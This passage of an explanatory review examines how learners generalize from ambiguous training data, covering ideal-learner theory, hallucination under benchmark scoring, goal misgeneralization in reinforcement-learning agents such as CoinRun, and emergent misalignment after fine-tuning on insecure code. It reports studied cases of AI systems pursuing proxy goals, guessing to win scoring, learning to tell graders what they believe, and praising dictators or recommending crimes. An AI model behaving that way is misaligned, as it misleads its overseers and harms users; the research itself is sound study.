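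Under this standard, the ideal learner's confidence depends on how many bits it takes to describe E. If "saferous" needs 20 bits more than "safe", it gets about a millionth of the weight, and training does not change that ratio. If the vantage point already contains a convenient way to express E and the difference is only 3 bits, the ratio is 1 to 8, so an ideal learner considering only these two hypotheses would give dangerous behavior after release a probability of 11%.

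### Objections to the universal standard

Nobody can run this test exactly, because the ideal learner is incomputable. Calculating its probabilities would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. One can approximate the ideal learner by running all programs side by side, but a 100-bit program would then get only one part in 10³⁰ of the computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the standard is an idealization, which shows how much any learner could get out of the data with unlimited computation. Vision scientists use an ideal observer in a similar way, but they can usually calculate its answers, whereas researchers here have to argue about what the ideal learner would conclude.

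A second objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Goodman made the same point when he argued that "green" would be the complicated idea to people whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". Ebtekar and colleagues answer that if the vantage point includes every language the learner knows, using any one of them adds only the few bits needed to specify it.

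This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but the remaining differences can matter. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that enough data will outweigh them, which is true when the hypotheses make different predictions about the data. But misgeneralization often involves hypotheses that agree on all the training data. If one language favors the first of two such hypotheses by 10 bits and another favors the second by 10 bits, the odds stay at about 1,000 to 1 in opposite directions, however much training data there is.

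The guarantee also covers only log loss, which allows a learner to hedge. Under a loss that counts wrong answers, an adversary who knew the ideal learner's probabilities could always choose the bit the learner considered less likely. The ideal learner would then be wrong every time, while one of the two constant guesses, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unnatural because constructing it requires the learner's probabilities, which are incomputable. They suspect that a similar guarantee holds for other losses but have not proved one, so the theorem does not yet directly apply to classification accuracy.

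In 2011 Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter called Solomonoff induction a "gold standard" for inductive reasoning. Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg have challenged that view. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), Neth argues that the usual replies to two objections conflict. The objections are that the ideal learner depends on the choice of language and that it can't be computed. The replies are that different versions of the learner converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist, but the approximations do not always converge. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal learner may predict badly. They make the weaker claim that no predictor people could realistically build would do much better.

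### Stand-ins that researchers can use

The simplest substitute is a synthetic task. Researchers choose a prior, draw a rule from it, generate training data from the rule, and calculate the posterior predictive distribution exactly. This gives a clear standard for new data of the same kind, but not for data that the prior excluded.

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár illustrates the difficulty in *A Research Question*. A model trains on sequences of two symbols, A and B. In half of the sequences, say, each symbol is an A with probability 2/3, and in the rest the probability is 1/3. What will the model predict in a sequence where the probability of an A is 1/2?

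A Bayesian learner with the training prior considers only the two original proportions. After 55 As and 45 Bs, it gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the proportion is 2/3. If it stays that confident and predicts accordingly, its average loss is 1.085 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a learner that predicts 1/2. But how a model predicts on such sequences hardly affects its training loss, because the chance that a training sequence of 1,000 symbols has between 450 and 550 As is less than one in a trillion. Two models could therefore be practically identical in training even if one follows Bayes' rule here and the other switches to the observed frequency. The second would predict better, although it would depart from the ideal learner for the training prior.

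Another stand-in is an average over many networks. Researchers choose a prior over the weights, usually a Gaussian, and average the networks' predictions, giving more influence to networks that fit the training data better. If the labels have no noise, this amounts to drawing networks at random from the prior and averaging the predictions of those that fit every training example.

In practice, researchers can only approximate the average for a large network, and nobody chooses a Gaussian prior because it expresses a real belief about birds or dogs. The prior can also have odd effects. Suppose a pixel is always 0 in training, so its weight never affects the output and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the rest of the network contributes a score of +2, where a positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog".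 If the pixel takes the value 3 in a new picture, 25% of the networks in the average switch to "dog". A training method that penalizes large weights would set the unused weight to zero, so the pixel could not change the label. Whether the extra uncertainty is reasonable depends on whether the new pixel value might matter, and the Gaussian was not chosen to represent that.

Researchers can also train a stronger learner on the same data. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) calls trained networks "approximate ideal observers" because someone may always develop a better network. People outperform these networks on many tasks, which suggests that the approximation is often poor.

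This comparison is more informative when the stronger learner succeeds. If it avoids a mistake without extra data, some available learning method could have avoided that mistake, as when the support vector machine proved more robust than the image networks in Richardson and Weiss's experiment. If it fails, both learners may share an unsuitable bias. Even a success could be due to a bias that happens to suit one task, so the stronger learner should do well on many tasks. It should also have no additional pre-training, because that would give it more information to draw on.

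The sparsity account of Aaronson and colleagues replaces program length with the number of features a rule uses. In their version of Goodman's puzzle, the features are the time and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The "green" rule uses only the type of stone, while the "grue" rule also uses the time, so the learner should prefer "green".

Sparsity is easier to calculate than program length, but it requires a list of features. The list can't consist only of pixels, because neither "bird" nor "background" is a single pixel. Even if both are on the list, a rule that uses one is as sparse as a rule that uses the other. Mixing the features together can also turn a rule that depends on one feature into a rule that depends on many. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the account to rules that depend on a few combinations of features. The number of examples needed can then grow in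 proportion to the number of features rather than to its logarithm.

### Whether trained networks approximate Bayesian learning

If ordinary training approximated Bayesian learning under a sensible prior, a surprising answer would be more likely to be a reasonable inference from the training data. There is some evidence that training does approximate this. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) treats a network's architecture as a prior over functions. On small problems with true-or-false inputs, combining this prior with the training data accurately predicted which functions networks learned by gradient descent. The prior strongly favored simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related proof that, among wide networks with random weights, functions that a much narrower network could compute are unusually common. They caution that a narrow network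 is similar, but not equivalent, to a short program.

Language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2022) explains this with a simplified model of text in which every document has a hidden concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can infer a prompt's concept from the examples in the same way. Other researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even perfect training data of this kind would not determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs. If it generalizes well, that must be partly due to biases it had before training.

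Accurate answers do not show that a network represents a posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained small networks on tasks with known posteriors, such as combining two noisy cues. An earlier study had taken part of such a network, attached it to a new one that received a third cue, and found that the combination performed optimally. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a layer that only copied its inputs would have worked just as well, so this result does not show that the first network had computed its uncertainty.

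A hidden layer that represented only the posterior would have discarded most other details of the inputs. In the cue-combination networks, a decoder could recover the posterior fairly well from the hidden layer, but it could also recover the original inputs about as well as it could from a layer that copied them. The networks had reformatted the inputs instead of reducing them to a posterior.

Some networks were trained on only two levels of input reliability and then tested on others. By the end of training, the cue-combination networks in the hardest of these tests behaved like a good estimator that assigns the same uncertainty to every trial. Networks that tracked a changing quantity were also accurate, including at unfamiliar noise levels, but their hidden layers represented the posterior even less well. These networks are tiny, so the results may not carry over to language models, but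 they show that a network can match a Bayesian learner's best estimates without having the information about uncertainty needed for other decisions.

### When a likely sentence beats the right one

The ideal answer also depends on the task a model was trained on. Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that this training would affect their performance on other tasks. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a common kind of sentence, but 13% when the answer was improbable.

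Rot-13 has only one correct decoding, so, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the probability of the decoded sentence should not matter. But relying on probability makes sense if the model reads the cipher unreliably. Suppose its reading favors the correct sentence over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar sentence is 100 times as common. The posterior odds are then 5 to 1 for the wrong sentence. This inference is good if messages usually contain ordinary sentences, but poor if an experimenter deliberately chose strange ones. Models sometimes changed an improbable but correct sentence into a more probable one, which is consistent with this explanation.

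An ideal observer that could decode every letter without error would ignore the prior. So the model's flaw is its unreliable decoding, and relying on likely sentences partly makes up for it. Better reasoning should therefore weaken the prior's effect. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, often outperformed earlier models on such tasks. But according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

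### Hallucination as a response to scoring

Language models also hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this follows from the losses used to train and evaluate the models.

Kalai and colleagues begin with initial training on text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a learner cannot work out one that it has not seen. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. They prove that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text must make errors at roughly this rate or higher, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict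 text poorly.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so a model that always guessed when unsure would rank above an otherwise identical one that never did.

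They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the best reply for a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Best reply |
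|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The model's belief is the same in every row, so a guess under the first rule would not show that it had misjudged its knowledge; the loss would be at fault. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule of this kind provides only an incentive and does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

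It also does not ensure that the model will act on the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with an equivalent rule in the prompt. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower it. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they scored 0.037.

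Larger models respond more. Moon describes a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

These results count against the idea that the models work out the best reply for whichever loss they are given. They do not refute the claim that grading encourages guessing, because a rule in a prompt is different from a rule used in training. Moon also trained one model to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. After training at two thresholds, the model did not follow new thresholds consistently. With four, it answered less often as the threshold rose but still departed too far from the rule it had been taught.

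## Reinforcement-learning agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it collects more reward. Designers choose the rewards to express a goal, but the rewards the agent receives in training may fit other goals as well. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a proxy goal, which produces the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this failure.

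### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

An agent that earns little reward in a new environment may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have stopped working. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. Either the agent is seeking some goal, or it is a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They calculate how probable the path is under each explanation, averaged over many possible goals or rules. If the reward is low but goal-seeking makes the path more probable, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. They checked this definition on simulated paths through a grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-seeking, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had a 7% probability.

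The definition Shah and colleagues use also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model meets it if a little tuning would enable the model to do the intended task in the new setting, but its actual behavior fits some other goal. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and touching it ends the level. Because the coin was always in that position, the original game could not show whether an agent was heading for the coin or just moving right.

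Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

An agent like this still hits some coins by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward, which is stronger evidence that it was not using the coin.

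When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin placed randomly within only the last fifth of the level learned to find it in other parts of the level too.

"Go to the end" is only one description of the proxy goal, because moving right, reaching the end wall and getting the coin all coincide in training. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the two learned different proxies. The reward estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases.

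### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe a different case, in which the agent keeps receiving evidence of its mistake. The agent has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the losses and started exploring. It was clearly still competent, since it navigated a world full of obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent suffered an ordinary loss of competence and got stuck near the top of the map.

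### What an ideal learner could infer

In every CoinRun training level, the agent gets the reward by reaching a coin at the right end. These observations are equally probable whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the end, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. An ideal learner's posterior therefore stays equal to its prior however many levels it sees, as with the birds whose backgrounds always matched.

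The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as a case of a model drawing "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. But going for the coin and going for the end of the level fit that data equally well, so an agent that learns either goal has made no error of inference. People probably find the coin the more obvious goal because they know other games, and the training levels did not contain that knowledge.

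This defense does not cover every case. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The training rewards had shown that apples were valuable and shields were not, so an ideal learner would have switched to apples. An ideal learner would also have stopped following the bad guide after a few losses, unless its prior had almost ruled out unreliable partners.

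When the data do not favor either goal, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this bias in 108 agents that had learned to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in a maze. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, with a larger difference in score meaning a stronger preference. For pairs left out of the fit, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, although training did not require this.

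In these agents, shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether color or shape matters more must therefore depend on details of the objects, the network or the training.

Brown and Young trained some agents first on one object and then on another, and these agents kept some preference for the first object's features. An ideal learner might do the same, since the second stage gave no evidence that the first object had lost its value. But when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. This is harder to defend as rational, because a learner that treats both stages as evidence about one fixed task should reach the same posterior in either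 order. Order could still matter to a learner that expects goals to change.

### Hedging between goals

An agent can draw the right conclusion from ambiguous data and still act on it badly. Suppose the real goal is equally likely to be the coin or the end of the level, and the agent gets no feedback until the level is over. Going directly to the real goal earns a return of 1, and fetching the coin on the way to the end earns 0.95 whichever goal is real.

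| Plan | Return if the coin is the goal | Return if the end is the goal | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the end | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Get the coin and stop | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Get the coin, then go to the end | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Visiting both is by far the best plan. It beats going straight to the end whenever the coin has more than a 5% probability of being the goal, so even an agent that was 90% sure the end was the goal should fetch the coin. If the detour reduced the return by 60%, visiting both would yield only 0.40, and the agent should choose one goal. Ignoring a coin close to the path is therefore reasonable only if the agent is almost certain the coin is worthless. The training levels give no evidence for that, so the certainty would have to come from the agent's prior.

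Armstrong and colleagues show a clearer mistake. Their standard agent reached the right wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible behind it. By then, the agent would have lost nothing by going back. The level also had not ended, although in training it had always ended at that point. An ideal learner would have taken this as strong evidence that the goal was not "reach the end" and turned back.

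They also tested hedging with their company's proprietary method, which compared unrewarded images from 50 new levels with the training data. The method produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to the end of the level and one to the coin. The standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates got it in 65.4%, and when a person indicated which candidate was right, the agent got it in 71.7%. Hedging thus achieved half the improvement that came from knowing the goal. But these agents had also learned from levels with moved coins, which may explain part of the improvement.

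An uncertain agent can also ask for help. In the CoinRun experiments in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the agent could hand control to a mentor. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent was more likely to get help in levels that took a long time. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall first does no harm in CoinRun.

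When a wrong guess could do harm, averaging over goals may not be cautious enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging an action by a theory that is both plausible and cautious, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. Suppose a robot assigns 90% probability to the theory that breaking a vase is harmless and 10% to the theory that it is certainly harmful. The products are 0 and 0.1, so the robot should treat breaking the vase as harmful.

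Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. This result requires each theory to predict different data, but the two CoinRun goals predict the same training data. Shah and colleagues add that an agent may become too conservative if it acts only when all plausible goals agree.

### The best policy for an uncertain agent

If an agent knew its goal, visiting both goals would never be its best plan. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that this is a general feature of acting on limited training data. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task. An MDP specifies the possible states and actions, what follows from each action, and the reward. An agent that has seen only some levels does not know exactly which MDP it is in.

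Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a posterior over MDPs, given the training data D. They imagine that each test episode begins with a random draw from the posterior and that the agent does not learn the result. Even if the agent can see everything on the screen, part of its situation is hidden, namely the rules. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects the agent's lack of knowledge. The value of a policy π in it is

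J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the expected return of the policy in the MDP M, and the sum runs over all candidates. If the true task comes from the assumed prior, this value equals the policy's expected return at test time. The policy that maximizes it is therefore the best one for an agent with this prior and training data.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a map, which always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favors the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

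The best policy also learns during an episode. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture, with unlimited attempts and a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. The standard agent always gave the same answer for the same picture, so it repeated a wrong first guess indefinitely. Suppose the posterior probabilities of three labels are 50%, 30% and 20%. An agent that tries them in that order has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the posterior probabilities, and its expected penalty is about 1.9. The agent at the CoinRun wall behaved like the standard agent, which kept repeating its first guess.

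Nobody can calculate the posterior for a realistic game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with four policies, each trained on a different random selection of the training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from straying far from a combination of all four. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favors. After training on 200 levels of each of four games, it clearly outperformed a standard agent on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth.

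This method would probably help less in the original CoinRun experiment. Every selection of training levels would still have the coin at the right end, so no difference in training data could make the four policies disagree about the goal. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the new levels were of the same kind as the training levels, and the uncertainty came mostly from training on too few levels.

### Training against the worst case

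In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training sets in which a few levels separate the true goal from a proxy goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. In a distinguishing level, some such policy falls short of the best true return by more than a set amount C. In one of their maze tasks, a mouse has to find cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most of the others are distinguishing.

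Standard training maximizes the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may stop at this policy. If all the levels the agent meets after training are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy can lose more than 0.8 on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it leaves out the agent's inductive bias.

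Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest minimizing the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses levels to make the regret as large as possible, and the agent trains on those levels. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret is high. A policy that is best on every level has no regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 in return on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the levels met after training, even if all of them are distinguishing.

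The experiments used three mazes: one with cheese in the corner, one where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and one where the mouse collected keys to open chests. In training, the key maze usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys were useless.

With standard training, the agents pursued the proxy goal unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, though 1% was enough in the dish maze. The regret-based methods stored high-regret levels and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. The strongest version also made small changes to the stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

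For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the more practical versions estimated it using the highest return from any earlier attempt at the level. In the key game, agents rarely scored well by chance on distinguishing levels, so this estimate was too low and the adversary missed those levels. The method that edited levels then did worse than standard training.

The guarantee also requires an adversary that can find or create distinguishing levels. When training included no such levels, the main versions of the methods still misgeneralized. An additional version started with none but succeeded because its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. If it is wrong in some rare situation, an adversary selecting for high regret might concentrate training on that error.

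### One level can settle the matter

An ideal learner would need far fewer distinguishing levels. If rewards are free of errors, one level in which the mouse reaches an empty corner and gets no reward rules out "reach the corner", and a reward for finding the cheese supports the true goal. If 1% of rewards are misreported, each level that clearly separates the goals favors the cheese by 99 to 1. A learner that started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the corner would favor the cheese by almost 10 to 1 after two such levels.

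If 1% of 100,000 training levels had the cheese away from the corner, there would be 1,000 such levels. Agents that still headed for the corner at that share therefore learned badly from their data. Their objective contributed to the failure, since ignoring the rare levels reduced average return so little, but it did not require the failure, because an exact maximizer of average return would have gone to the cheese in those levels too. Training on worst-case regret gives the rare levels more weight, which compensates for a learner that responds too weakly to them.

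However, a level has to distinguish between the right hypotheses. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random in a region in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region. To their surprise, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Cheese one square from the corner rules out "go to the exact corner", but not "go to that part of the maze and look for cheese there". An ideal learner could use the second rule too, because it fits every training level.

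### A theorem about ambiguous goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, the method may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations and performs very badly on the intended one.

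The proof depends on the assumption that the training method does not favor any agent over another that does equally well in training. Actual training methods do favor some agents, as Brown and Young's fairly predictable agents show. The theorem therefore shows that training performance alone cannot guarantee that an agent has the right goal, but it does not show that the wrong goal is likely.

Friedl and colleagues apply it to systems that answer questions. Suppose an engineer grades a system's judgments about whether pieces of code are correct, and makes no mistakes during training. The system may learn to report either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would believe it is. These two goals produce different answers only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

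A second theorem covers an engineer who makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that performs optimally will then give the answers the engineer believes. In Bayesian terms, each mistaken grade is a distinguishing level that favors the wrong goal. An ideal learner would reach the same conclusion, so the designers would have to correct the grades rather than improve the algorithm.

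### What "intended" refers to

The word "misgeneralization" suggests that the agent missed a natural way to extend its training data. Nate Soares objects to the term in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, where he distinguishes two systems that make people happy in training and do terrible things later. One cares about "making people happy" but pursues it in an extreme form. The other never had that goal. It made people happy only because a balance of other goals happened to have that effect, so it has no idea of happiness that it could have extended wrongly.

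A similar objection applies to CoinRun. The reward function was correct even for the moved coins, since it would have rewarded the agent for touching them. But the agent received only the function's output on the training levels, which was consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the exit. Another team could have built the same levels to teach agents to reach the exit, with the coin as decoration. The training data would have been identical, but that team would have considered it a failure if an agent turned back for a coin.

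The term "goal misgeneralization" is still useful to designers, who need to know when a competent agent will do something they do not want. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are unavoidable in CoinRun if the learner's biases do not match the intended behavior.

Designers can often make the training data reflect more of what they want, for example by placing the coins randomly. Plaut doubts that they can do this for every situation. A robot that learned to make coffee on tidy counters cannot tell whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Its designers could add vases to the training data, but not every object that might stand on a counter, so Plaut wants the robot to recognize its uncertainty and ask.

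## Language models that draw broad conclusions from narrow training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Developers usually expect it to change how a language model does one kind of task and little else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, including answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

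The insecure code is strong evidence that the assistant is not careful and helpful in everything. But it fits both an assistant that is harmful only in code and one that is harmful in general, much as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals.

### Insecure code, old bird names and the Terminator

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found harmful answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterward because they showed interesting behavior, so 6% is the fairer estimate. In most studies of this kind, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer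 typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same code presented as material for a security course. The effect largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

Later experiments on "weird generalization" used harmless training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains that one set consisted of 208 bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. After fine-tuning on these names, a model could answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, such as by claiming that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but it behaved like the evil Terminator of the first film when told that the year was 1984,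 when that film is set.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain these results as inference about a character. In the first stage of training, a language model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave in order to predict text well. Later training makes the model respond as one character, the Assistant.

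In the formal version of the persona selection model, the first stage of training provides a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and each later training example shifts probability toward characters who would have given the response in that example. For example, someone who hides flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses the bird names of 1838 is more likely to live in the 19th century.

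Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and each insecure program is twice as likely to come from a malicious Assistant as from a helpful one. Ten programs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If both were equally likely to write each program, the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000. This would explain the security-course result, since a helpful Assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

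Some evidence suggests that models make similar inferences while reading. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model with an ordinary prompt gave low probabilities to the opening words of text written in another character's voice. Over the next several dozen tokens, its predictions approached those it made when the prompt described the character. The paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative, and any model that uses context well would show this pattern.

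### Why the shift is incomplete

By the same arithmetic, 6,000 examples that each favored malice by only 1.01:1 would together raise the odds from 1:1,000 to about 10²³:1. Yet the model gave harmful answers in 20% of samples on one set of questions and 6% on the other. For the probability of malice to end at 20%, the average likelihood ratio would have to be about 1.0009.

A malicious character might not answer every question harmfully, which could explain part of the gap. But the calculation also leaves out a character who is harmful only in code, and only the prior can distinguish that character from one who is harmful everywhere. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

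| Character | Prior | After 6,000 insecure programs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful everywhere | 99.5% | About 0% |
| Harmful only in code | 0.4% | 80% |
| Harmful everywhere | 0.1% | 20% |

If the model draws a character from this posterior for each answer, 20% of its answers on other subjects will be harmful. For that figure to be 6%, the prior would have to favor the narrow character by about 16 to 1. But if the prior is chosen to match the result, the match is no evidence for the account. Bowers and Davis objected to this practice in psychology.

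It is also unclear which prior would be reasonable. Much insecure code presumably comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, and a learner whose prior reflects this should not readily infer that the Assistant is malicious in general. But "harmful" is a shorter description than "harmful in code but helpful otherwise," so a program-length prior would favor the broadly harmful character, just as it favors "safe" over "saferous."

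### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the source of this preference in the training process. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and Turner's group found that general misalignment is much easier to learn than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability.

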